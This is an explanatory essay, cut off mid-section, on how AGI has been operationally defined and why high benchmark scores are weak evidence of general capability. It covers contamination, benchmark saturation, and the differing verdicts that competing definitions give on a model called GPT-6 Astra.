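# Operational Definitions of AGI and Confirmation Bias in Reading Benchmark Success

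## AGI, benchmarks and what a high score is taken to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do or learn the range of cognitive tasks that people can, though researchers dispute exactly what that means. Narrow AI, by contrast, handles one kind of task, such as playing chess. The field has no agreed test for AGI. People who claim that it has arrived, or is near, usually cite results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. They did so in September 2026, when OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra set off a dispute over whether AGI had arrived. How strongly a high score supports such a claim depends on how AGI is defined and what the benchmark measures.

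### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. The paper considers how molecular manufacturing and advanced AI might upset the military balance between great powers. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire and reason with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in almost any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. The definition combines a hardware property, a mental ability and an economic role, and a system could have one of these without the others. Gubrud gave no test for any of them,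 and hardly needed one for a forecast about arms races.

The term spread by another route, which AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book took that title, and Goertzel began to use the phrase widely. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

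The main alternative term at the time was "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it partly because its opposite is "weak AI", which is an odd label for a chess computer as strong as IBM's Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel acknowledges that "AGI", the term he prefers, has faults too. "Intelligence" has no settled meaning (Legg and a co-author collected more than 70 definitions), and no real system will be totally general, since each will solve some kinds of problem better than others. Generality is therefore a matter of degree. Anyone who calls a system an AGI has to decide how much generality is enough, and competing definitions set different thresholds.

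### Turing's substitution

Alan Turing had run into the same difficulty with the word "think". *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing reasoned that if the meaning of the words came from common usage, the way to answer would be an opinion poll. He thought this was absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. Typed messages hide the players' looks and voices, and the questions can cover almost any subject, from sonnets to chess endings.

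Turing raised an objection to his own proposal that also applies to many later tests. A machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and so play the game badly. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. Success in the game therefore counts in a machine's favor, but failure shows rather little.

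Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This forecast specifies a judge, a time limit and a figure, which is most of what a usable test needs. It took longer than fifty years, but in 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the game in which judges took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations, well above the 30% implied by his forecast. But Turing had conceded that opinions would differ on whether the game was a fair replacement for the original question, and passing the test cannot settle that disagreement, which is about the test itself.

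### What an operational definition settles and what it leaves out

An operational definition specifies the measurements, conditions and threshold that determine whether a term applies. The idea goes back to Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him. Every known gauge broke down at those pressures, so he had to work out what a statement about pressure could mean when no instrument could measure it. In 1927 he answered that a concept is "nothing more than a set of operations", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces in detail. He later admitted that this view went too far.

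To take an everyday case, MedlinePlus, a US government health site, describes fever as a temporary rise in body temperature in response to illness. A thermometer can't show whether illness caused the rise, so the site gives thresholds. A child has a fever at 38°C in the rectum, 37.5°C in the mouth or 37.2°C under the arm. Any parent can apply these, and two parents with the same thermometer will agree. But the measurement conditions are part of the definition. A reading of 37.3°C is a fever under the arm but not in the mouth. The time of day also matters. *Fever Incidence Is Much Lower in the Morning than the Evening* reports a large daily cycle in fevers among patients arriving at US hospitals.

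The threshold is also an imperfect sign of infection, which is usually what the doctor wants to know about. Exercise, heavy clothing and a hot room all raise body temperature, so a healthy child who has been running about may cross the threshold. Some serious infections cause no fever at all. *Is age associated with different vital signs in adults presenting to hospital*, a meta-analysis of adults with bacterial infections, found that older patients were about 11% less likely than younger ones to arrive with a fever. A doctor who relied on the threshold alone would treat the healthy child and send home some of the older patients who had infections.

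Doctors can recognize these as errors only because "fever" and "infection" mean more to them than a number. If the measurement were the whole meaning, the method would be valid automatically, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The same is true if someone defines AGI as a score of 90% on a certain test. That definition makes it easy to decide whether a system is AGI, but it leaves out the question most people wanted answered.

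Psychologists have long faced this problem. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) gives the standard classroom example of a researcher who cannot measure anger directly, so he measures loudness of voice or blood pressure. Anger is the construct, the unobserved property the researcher wants to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct. A loud voice is some evidence of anger in an office but much weaker evidence at a football match, so a measure that is valid in one setting may not be valid in another.

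In AI, the construct may be reasoning, coding skill or general intelligence. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, describes a chain from a phenomenon to a task, then to a metric, and finally to a claim about the phenomenon. Each link can fail separately, so a benchmark with well-written questions and correctly calculated scores can still give little support to the claim.

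### From a set of tasks to a published score

In a traditional benchmark, researchers split their data into a training set and a test set. Developers can use the training set however they like, and the resulting models are ranked by their performance on the test set. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls this the one simple trick that machine learning depends on.

The procedure has more steps for current language models. The benchmark's makers write or collect tasks and decide what counts as a correct answer. Testers then run the model inside a harness, the software that passes it inputs, stores its memory and gives it tools such as a web browser or a place to run code. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, marks each answer. The testers publish the average mark as a single score, often beside the scores of other models or of people.

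A high score on MMLU, a test of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, can include many lucky guesses. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, according to *BYOB*, a newsletter essay on benchmarks. Each question has four options, so a model that had the right answer to 82% of the questions and guessed at the rest would be expected to score about the same. The successor test, MMLU-Pro, offers ten options, which cuts the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 10%. This change alone could lower a model's score by several points.

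A more serious difficulty is contamination, the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. Statisticians advised researchers to keep their test sets locked away, but researchers put them on the internet, where developers now gather training data. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software faults, is a clear case. OpenAI checked whether three leading models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) had been trained on the solutions, and *BYOB* reports that all three had. Given a task's identifier and a brief hint, each could reproduce the original repair, including variable names and comments that appear nowhere in the problem description. For those items, a correct answer is weak evidence of coding skill.

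The remedy is to use held-out tasks, which testers keep from developers and out of training data until they run the test. Eleven mathematicians did this in 2026 with First Proof, a set of ten research problems from their own unpublished work. Such sets take a lot of work to make and tend to be small. With ten problems, one lucky or unlucky answer moves the score by ten percentage points.

Benchmarks do have a good record of ranking models. For most of the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers on a collection called ImageNet, and a model that did better there generally did better elsewhere. To test how far this held, researchers built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that matched ImageNet in size but otherwise differed from it as much as possible. They trained the main models of the period on it from scratch and found that they ranked in the same order. The accuracies did not carry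 over, even between similar datasets. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

This matters because claims about AGI seldom rest on a ranking. They usually rest on a score being above the human average or close to 100%, and the level of a score has been less reliable than the ranking. The ImageNet evidence also comes from models that all trained on the same data. Language models train on different and mostly undisclosed data, so a weaker model may rank higher because it trained more on similar tasks.

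### How quickly hard benchmarks fill up

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language benchmarks, argues that if a saturated benchmark was valid, the task can count as solved. Otherwise, saturation mainly shows that the test can no longer measure improvement.

This cycle began before the present systems. Models passed the non-expert human score on GLUE, a language test released in 2018, within a year, and a harder version followed in 2019. The same happened to much harder tests in 2025 and 2026. By October 2026, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, listed among its "Legacy Evaluations" the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and even Humanity's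 Last Exam. Tests can also be listed there for other reasons, such as faulty questions. SWE-bench Verified had both high scores and faulty questions. When OpenAI declared it no longer suitable in February 2026, the company's audit found that 59.4% of the problems its best model could not reliably solve had checks that rejected correct solutions.

The best-known measure of the pace comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley that times human programmers on software tasks and then estimates the length of task that a model can complete about half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the figures:

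| Model | Release | Length of task, in human working time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the length grew 18-fold in 14 months. The last value is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the figure for o1 is exact, the true growth could be from about 7-fold to about 100-fold. The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to find its upper limit, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR still faced this difficulty in November, when its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

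When his gauges broke, Bridgman built new ones and required them to agree with the old ones wherever both could take a reading. Benchmark makers replace their tests more freely. Models now score nearly perfectly on many tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, but on its 2025 replacement, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the best general-purpose model initially scored 23.9%. Two tests with almost the same name can therefore give very different impressions of how capable models are.

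Lee notes that most benchmarks, including METR's, use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. Much human work has none of these features. It depends on other people and other tasks, its goals shift along the way, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. A system that saturates every benchmark of this kind could be either good or poor at such work, and its scores would look the same in both cases. The pace of saturation therefore doesn't establish when success on tasks justifies the claim that a system has general capability, though it makes the question more pressing.

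## Operational definitions of AGI and the different verdicts they give

By the end of 2025, researchers had published at least three verdicts on whether OpenAI's GPT-4 was AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that GPT-4 and its rivals already were. That year, a group at Google DeepMind rated that generation of chat models "Emerging AGI", the first step on its scale. In 2025, a third group scored GPT-4 at 27%, where 100% means AGI.

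These researchers counted different things as achievement, so more testing of GPT-4 would not have settled their disagreement. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig counted the range of tasks a system can take on. The DeepMind group also counted how well it does those tasks compared with people. The 2025 group counted whether a system has each of the mental abilities of an educated adult. Other definitions are based on economic value, efficiency in learning, or reward.

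### Performance on tasks, by level and breadth

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues introduced the DeepMind scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). They reviewed nine definitions, including Turing's game and Gubrud's comparison with the brain, and drew six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so consciousness is irrelevant. It should cover both breadth and quality of performance. It should require a system to perform cognitive tasks and learn new ones, but not to perform physical tasks. Success in tests should be enough without deployment, since legal or ethical concerns may keep a capable system out of use. The tasks should be ones that people value, even if they are hard to score automatically. The definition should also define stages on the way to AGI as well as the end point.

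These principles lead to a six-level scale. A later paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), summarizes its upper thresholds.

| Level | Performance required |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None (a calculator, for example) |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
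| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A narrow system needs this performance only on its own task, so DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is at level 4. A general system needs it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chat models were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, which made them Emerging AGI overall. No public system had reached Competent AGI, the level that Morris and colleagues think best fits most earlier definitions. They place OpenAI's definition higher, at Exceptional, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's at Emerging. On this scale, much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is about which level should count as AGI.

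The scale does not specify a list of tasks, and "most" means little without one. A system that is Competent at 60 out of 100 tasks qualifies as a Competent AGI. If someone adds 30 reasonable tasks that it fails, it is Competent at only 46% and no longer qualifies, although the system has not changed. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that unambiguous classification needs a standardized set of tasks, but they do not supply one. Their table also has only two columns for breadth, narrow and general, while *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* divides generality into several levels.

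The comparison group matters just as much. Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing only against people who are literate and fluent in English. A newer proposal from the same company, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), recommends a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, co-wrote both papers.

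Suppose that 5% of adults can program, and that a system programs better than everyone who can't but worse than everyone who can. It would outperform 95% of all adults but none of the skilled ones. Burnell and colleagues propose to measure broader abilities than programming, but the same difference would arise for any skill that few adults have.

Those broader abilities are ten "cognitive faculties": perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give people and systems the same held-out tasks, with the same instructions, response format and access to tools, and an independent party would audit the results. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the human sample the system beats on each faculty.

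Burnell and colleagues specify more of the test conditions than Morris and colleagues did, but they are cautious about the threshold. They say a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, but even one at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. They point to large gaps in the available tests, especially for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. The profiles they print describe hypothetical systems.

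### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To qualify, a system must be able to do many kinds of work without a person directing each step. The definition's main attraction is that it concerns an effect of AI that many people care about, whatever they think intelligence is.

The Charter doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose office work takes 45% of all working hours but earns 60% of all pay. A system that outperforms people at all office work and no manual work would meet the definition if work is measured by pay, but not if it is measured by hours. The Charter also leaves unclear whether manual work counts. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not intend to include it, since the company closed its robotics research division in 2021.

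"Outperform humans" is similarly ambiguous. The human could be an average worker in the occupation or one of the best, and it is unclear whether a system that does better work at ten times the cost would count. Autonomy has no threshold either. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance and treat it as one of five dimensions along which systems differ by degree, so "highly autonomous" would have to mean some point on such a scale.

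Definitions also differ on whether a system must actually do the work or only be capable of it. If it must do the work, a country could delay when it counts as AGI by banning it from hospitals and courts. Morris and colleagues prefer capability for this reason. But someone would then have to estimate the system's performance in jobs it has never done. That estimate would be difficult, and people could easily dispute it.

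OpenAI's Charter does not say who decides whether AGI has been achieved. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that people would probably not agree even on the year it was achieved. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a much more definite threshold for their contract, $100 billion in profits.

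### A profile of mental abilities

GPT-4's score of 27% comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult, both in the range of its mental abilities and in how good it is at each. It separates this definition from economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

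To make their definition measurable, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. The theory relies mainly on factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. It divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones, and most major clinical intelligence tests now follow it. The adapted version has ten domains worth 10% each.

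| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
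| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each domain has smaller parts with their own weights. In reasoning, for instance, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding what other people believe are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. GPT-5 lost 2 of the 4 points for induction and the single point for adaptation, which involves working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. In retrieval, both models scored 4 out of 6 for fluency and 0 out of 4 for avoiding hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

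The most striking result is that GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for memory storage. A typical test is to ask a system about a person it met or a story it read the day before. People remember such things without effort, but neither model retained them, although a user could paste the earlier text back in. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they can make a system look more general than it is. Another example is letting a model search the web because it can't reliably recall what it learned in training.

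Burnell and colleagues would treat those aids differently, because they recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools. They reason that developers often don't disclose a system's parts and that users never interact with the model alone. Under their approach, a model with a good searchable diary might do well on memory, while Hendrycks and colleagues could regard the diary as compensation for a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that this is awkward, similar to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

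The total depends on the weights. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each, and the other seven domains shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74% instead of 57% on the same results. GPT-4 would score about 41%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with no long-term memory storage could reach 90% and still be severely limited by this "amnesia". Adding the domain scores lets points in one domain make up for missing points in another, so they recommend publishing each domain's score alongside the total.

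A score of 100% is also a demanding threshold. It represents mastery of everything tested, which is more than a university education, so some well-educated adults would presumably fall short. Someone who read only the definition would expect most of them to pass.

Hendrycks and colleagues let anyone do the scoring. They specify tasks, give examples and let graders use the best tests available at the time, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions. But they acknowledge that graders may reach different totals, and they don't name anyone to resolve those disagreements.

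### Efficiency in acquiring skills

All the definitions so far credit a system for what it can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. AI researcher François Chollet rejected this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. Roughly, a system earns more credit for handling situations far from its experience, and less credit the more prior knowledge and practice it needed.

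Suppose two programs play an unfamiliar board game equally well, but one learned from 50 games and the other from 5 million. If they started with the same knowledge, the program that needed 50 games is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can raise a program's skill by training it on enough data.

Chollet turned the definition into a test called ARC, later ARC-AGI. In its original form, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, infers the rule that changes one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Most people find these puzzles easy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of a private set from the second version. The third version replaces the puzzles with small games whose rules the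 player must discover.

ARC-AGI measures only part of what the definition covers. Testers can count the moves or examples a model uses during a test, but a full measure of efficiency would also include its training, and companies seldom disclose what the training contained. Aguilera Briones notes that critics may also say the puzzles measure only an aptitude for puzzles. Defenders answer that the puzzles are varied and easy for people, so failing them reveals a real gap.

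No particular score on ARC-AGI means AGI. In 2024, Chollet suggested another criterion, that we will have AGI when nobody can create tests that are easy for people but impossible for AI (quoted in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). The advantage of this criterion is that a developer can't meet it by training for one test. However, failing to find such a test may only mean that nobody has thought of the right one yet.

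### Reward across all computable environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to define intelligence without any reference to people. They imagined an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and rewards in return. The environment could be a maze, a chess game or a stock market. An agent is more intelligent if it earns more reward across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

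Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses its actions.
- μ (mu) is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce, with total reward limited to 1 in each.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
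- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every additional bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting measure of the agent's intelligence.

For example, an environment with a 3-bit program has a weight of 1/8, and one with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that earns all the reward in the simpler environment and none elsewhere scores 0.125, while an agent that succeeds only in the more complex one scores about 0.001. Real environments need far longer programs, but the same principle applies. An agent must succeed in many environments to score well, so mastering one complicated game isn't enough.

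The formula specifies the tasks and how to combine the results more completely than any of the other definitions. Its main drawback is that nobody can calculate it, because no program can find the shortest program for every environment and there are infinitely many environments to try. The weights also depend on which programming language one uses to measure length. Researchers can test agents in a sample of environments, but then they again have to decide which tasks to include.

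The formula also ranks agents without setting a value of Υ that counts as general intelligence or human level. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that such definitions look neutral while leaving the values behind them unexamined. For example, the formula gives a trivial grid game more weight than the care of a hospital patient because the game's program is shorter, regardless of which matters more to people.

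### One system under six definitions

Definitions of AGI give different verdicts on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said future observers may see it as the model that marked the arrival of AGI, although Business Standard notes that OpenAI did not formally claim this in its launch materials. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating whole workflows.

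| Definition | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Operates computers, writes software, does research and office tasks | AGI, as GPT-4 already was |
| Levels of AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Percentages of tasks completed, not percentiles of skilled adults | At least Emerging; Competent is undecided |
| Economic value (OpenAI's Charter) | 59.3% on office tasks and 41.4% on workflows, with no comparison to workers across the economy | Not shown |
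| Mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Their paper scores only GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Undecided; needs full marks in all ten domains |
| Efficiency in learning (Chollet) | 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Strong on this test; AGI not established |
| Reward in all environments (Legg and Hutter) | Nobody can calculate the measure | None, since it has no threshold |

Astra is clearly AGI only under the definition that GPT-4 already met. More evidence would help with three of the others. Testers could compare Astra with skilled adults, grade it in all ten domains, or try it on other kinds of unfamiliar task. ARC Prize, the organization that runs ARC-AGI, does not regard the existing result as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and have fixed rules, unlike the real world. Further testing against the Charter's definition would be premature until someone decides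 which work counts and how to weigh it. No amount of testing would produce a verdict under Legg and Hutter's formula.

The definitions could give different verdicts even if the results were complete and undisputed, because they combine results differently. A system could earn full marks in nine of the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues and none in long-term memory storage. Its total would be 90%, so it would not be AGI by their definition. Burnell and colleagues would probably find it below the human median in memory, and therefore significantly weak in one faculty. Yet it might match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks and qualify as a Competent AGI on the scale of Morris and colleagues.

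### A framework for judging the definitions

Aguilera Briones argues that disagreements like these are partly about who has the authority to choose a definition. More evidence about a system can't settle whether it is AGI until somebody makes that choice, and the people best placed to make it often have an interest in the answer. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore offers a framework for judging definitions of AGI rather than proposing another one. The framework uses five criteria to grade how well each definition would serve if independent judges had to give a public verdict, with a grade of low, partial or high on each criterion.

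1. Operationalizability: whether the definition gives a test that competent judges could apply with the same result.
2. Generality: whether it requires breadth, either across domains fixed in advance or through transfer to unfamiliar conditions.
3. Autonomy: whether it makes clear if a system must act on its own. A definition can earn a high grade by requiring autonomy or by ruling that answers to prompts are enough.
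4. Comparison group: whether it says precisely which people, or what other standard, the system must match.
5. Stability: whether the same rule gives comparable verdicts over time, without changes after the results are known.

Aguilera Briones sorted definitions into families according to what they count as achievement and graded one example of each.

| Family and example | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison group | Stability |
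|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than people at many tasks (a composite) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic substitution (OpenAI's Charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of performance and breadth (Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Mental abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Efficiency in learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

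A sixth position is that people neither can nor should share a single definition, because any definition of intelligence contains disputed values. It offers no test, so it gets a low grade on the first criterion and no grade on the others. The framework does not add up the grades, because a total would hide the differences the framework is meant to show.

Each definition also gets a governance audit alongside its grades, covering who wrote it, what interests depend on its verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. The audit has no score, and a definition isn't false just because someone has an interest in its verdict. A company with money at stake wrote the Charter's definition and can revise the text internally, and no one has the job of certifying AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues took their theory of abilities from earlier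 psychologists with no stake in AI, but chose the weights and graded the models themselves.

Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about countries that adopt definitions written elsewhere. The 19 countries in a Latin American AI index produce about 6.6% of world output but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment. Such a government may not be able to write its own tests, but it could still build the expertise to examine a foreign company's announcement of AGI and refuse to base its laws on that announcement.

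To demonstrate the framework, Aguilera Briones applied it to a strong version of the claim that AGI has arrived, which holds that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This claim could be confirmed only under the performance definition, and only if judges accepted the chosen tasks as broad enough. Under the economic definition, the question stayed open without evidence that AI could replace workers broadly. Levels of AGI had rated the systems it assessed as Emerging. The claim was not confirmed under the definitions based on mental abilities and efficient learning either, and the sixth position ruled out giving a verdict.

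In the claim, the comparison with a "well-educated adult" means that a system beats such a person at many separate tasks. For Hendrycks and colleagues, it means that a system matches such a person in every domain, and their results show that GPT-5 is far from doing so. Someone who hears the claim may assume the second meaning when the evidence supports only the first.

A defender of the claim could reply that the stricter definitions set the wrong standard. If a system can do most of what an educated adult is paid to do, its inability to remember yesterday's conversation may seem a minor flaw. Aguilera Briones finds this reply forceful but treats it as an argument for choosing one definition over another, which people should make openly. It does not show that the system meets the stricter definitions.

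The work's main limit is that one person designed the criteria, chose the definitions, assigned every grade and wrote the claim to be tested. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and notes that nobody yet knows whether other judges would give the same grades. Two choices look open to challenge. The weakest definition in the table is a composite that no single author proposed, so its low grades may partly reflect how Aguilera Briones assembled it. The test by Hendrycks and colleagues received a high grade because it draws on standardized human tests, although they expect graders to differ.

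The verdicts also rely on evidence from 2024 and 2025, as Aguilera Briones makes clear. One reason for refusing certification was the 24% result on ARC-AGI-2, and Astra has since done much better on the next version. The claim would now be worth reassessing under Chollet's definition. The finding that the verdict changes with the definition is more secure, because it depends more on the definitions' wording than on the latest scores.

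### Whether to keep AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues go further and conclude from the disagreement that researchers should stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They describe six "traps" that make it hard to choose good research goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

In the "Illusion of Consensus", people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. "Supercharging Bad Science" occurs when a goal is so vague that no experiment could count against it, and researchers can decide afterwards that almost any result is progress. "Presuming Value-Neutrality" means presenting a choice about what society should want as purely technical.

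The "Goal Lottery" refers to goals that win through money or luck rather than merit. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues include both the Charter's emphasis on economic value and the pursuit of top benchmark scores in this category. They are skeptical even of ARC, which they think has become another contest for attention. "Generality Debt" builds up when developers rely on a tool's supposed generality to postpone deciding what it is for. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of inputs and success on unfamiliar data, and a system may have one without the others. The last trap, "Normalized Exclusion", means habitually setting goals without the communities that AI affects or the disciplines that study them. The cost of computing makes this worse by leaving much of the choice of goals to a few large companies.

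Their remedy is for researchers to state goals much more specifically, pursue many goals instead of one, and involve more people in choosing them. For example, a project to detect a certain cancer on scans has a definite purpose, and doctors can determine whether it succeeds.

The traps are real problems, but most of them would exist without the term AGI. Companies would still compete for the top of leaderboards, and computing would still be expensive. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that AGI makes these problems worse, but they give examples and no comparison that would show how much worse. Their case is strongest for the first two traps, which depend directly on the term's vagueness.

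One reply is that a vague goal can still guide research. Morris and colleagues note that human-level intelligence has been a goal of the field since the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched it, long before anyone could define it well. Medicine similarly pursues health without an agreed definition of perfect health, and its researchers make progress because each trial measures something specific, such as five-year survival. On this view, AI researchers can keep AGI as a general direction and use better definitions for particular steps.

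Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a version of this reply. They credit Morris and colleagues with bringing disagreements about AGI into the open. But they doubt that better definitions would be enough, because people value AGI as a goal for its promise of a single vision, and that conflicts with pursuing many. They also think the word has acquired so much cultural meaning that careful definitions won't stop interested parties from using it to seek money and power. If the field needs one overarching goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings.

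Medicine's goal of health is at least as vague as AGI, so vagueness alone can't be a reason to reject a guiding goal. Vagueness matters more when someone announces that the goal has been reached. People do announce that AGI has arrived, whereas doctors don't announce that medicine has achieved health, and no contract depends on their doing so. An announcement of AGI needs a list of tasks, a comparison group, test conditions and a threshold, even if the research that led to it did not.

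## The argument from task success to general capability, premise by premise

A definition with a list of tasks and a threshold tells people which results would make an announcement of AGI correct. They still need a reason to think that a benchmark score shows what the announcement claims. People who cite a high score usually rely on an argument with four premises, although they seldom write it out:

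1. The score records real success on the benchmark's items.
2. The items represent the tasks in the claim, such as software engineering or mathematical research.
3. The success comes from the capability that gives the test its name, such as reasoning.
4. That capability carries over to new tasks and to real work.

The conclusion is that the system has general capability.

Small doubts about the premises add up. Suppose someone is 90% confident of the first premise and 90% confident of each later one, given the earlier ones. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With 80% confidence at each step, it falls to 41%. If a premise failed, the conclusion could still be true, since a faulty test may miss a real ability, but the score would no longer be a good reason to believe it.

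### Whether the score records real success

A benchmark score can be too low because the grader rejected correct answers, or too high because the grader accepted bad ones or the system memorized answers during training. Auditors have found such problems in three of the best-known benchmarks.

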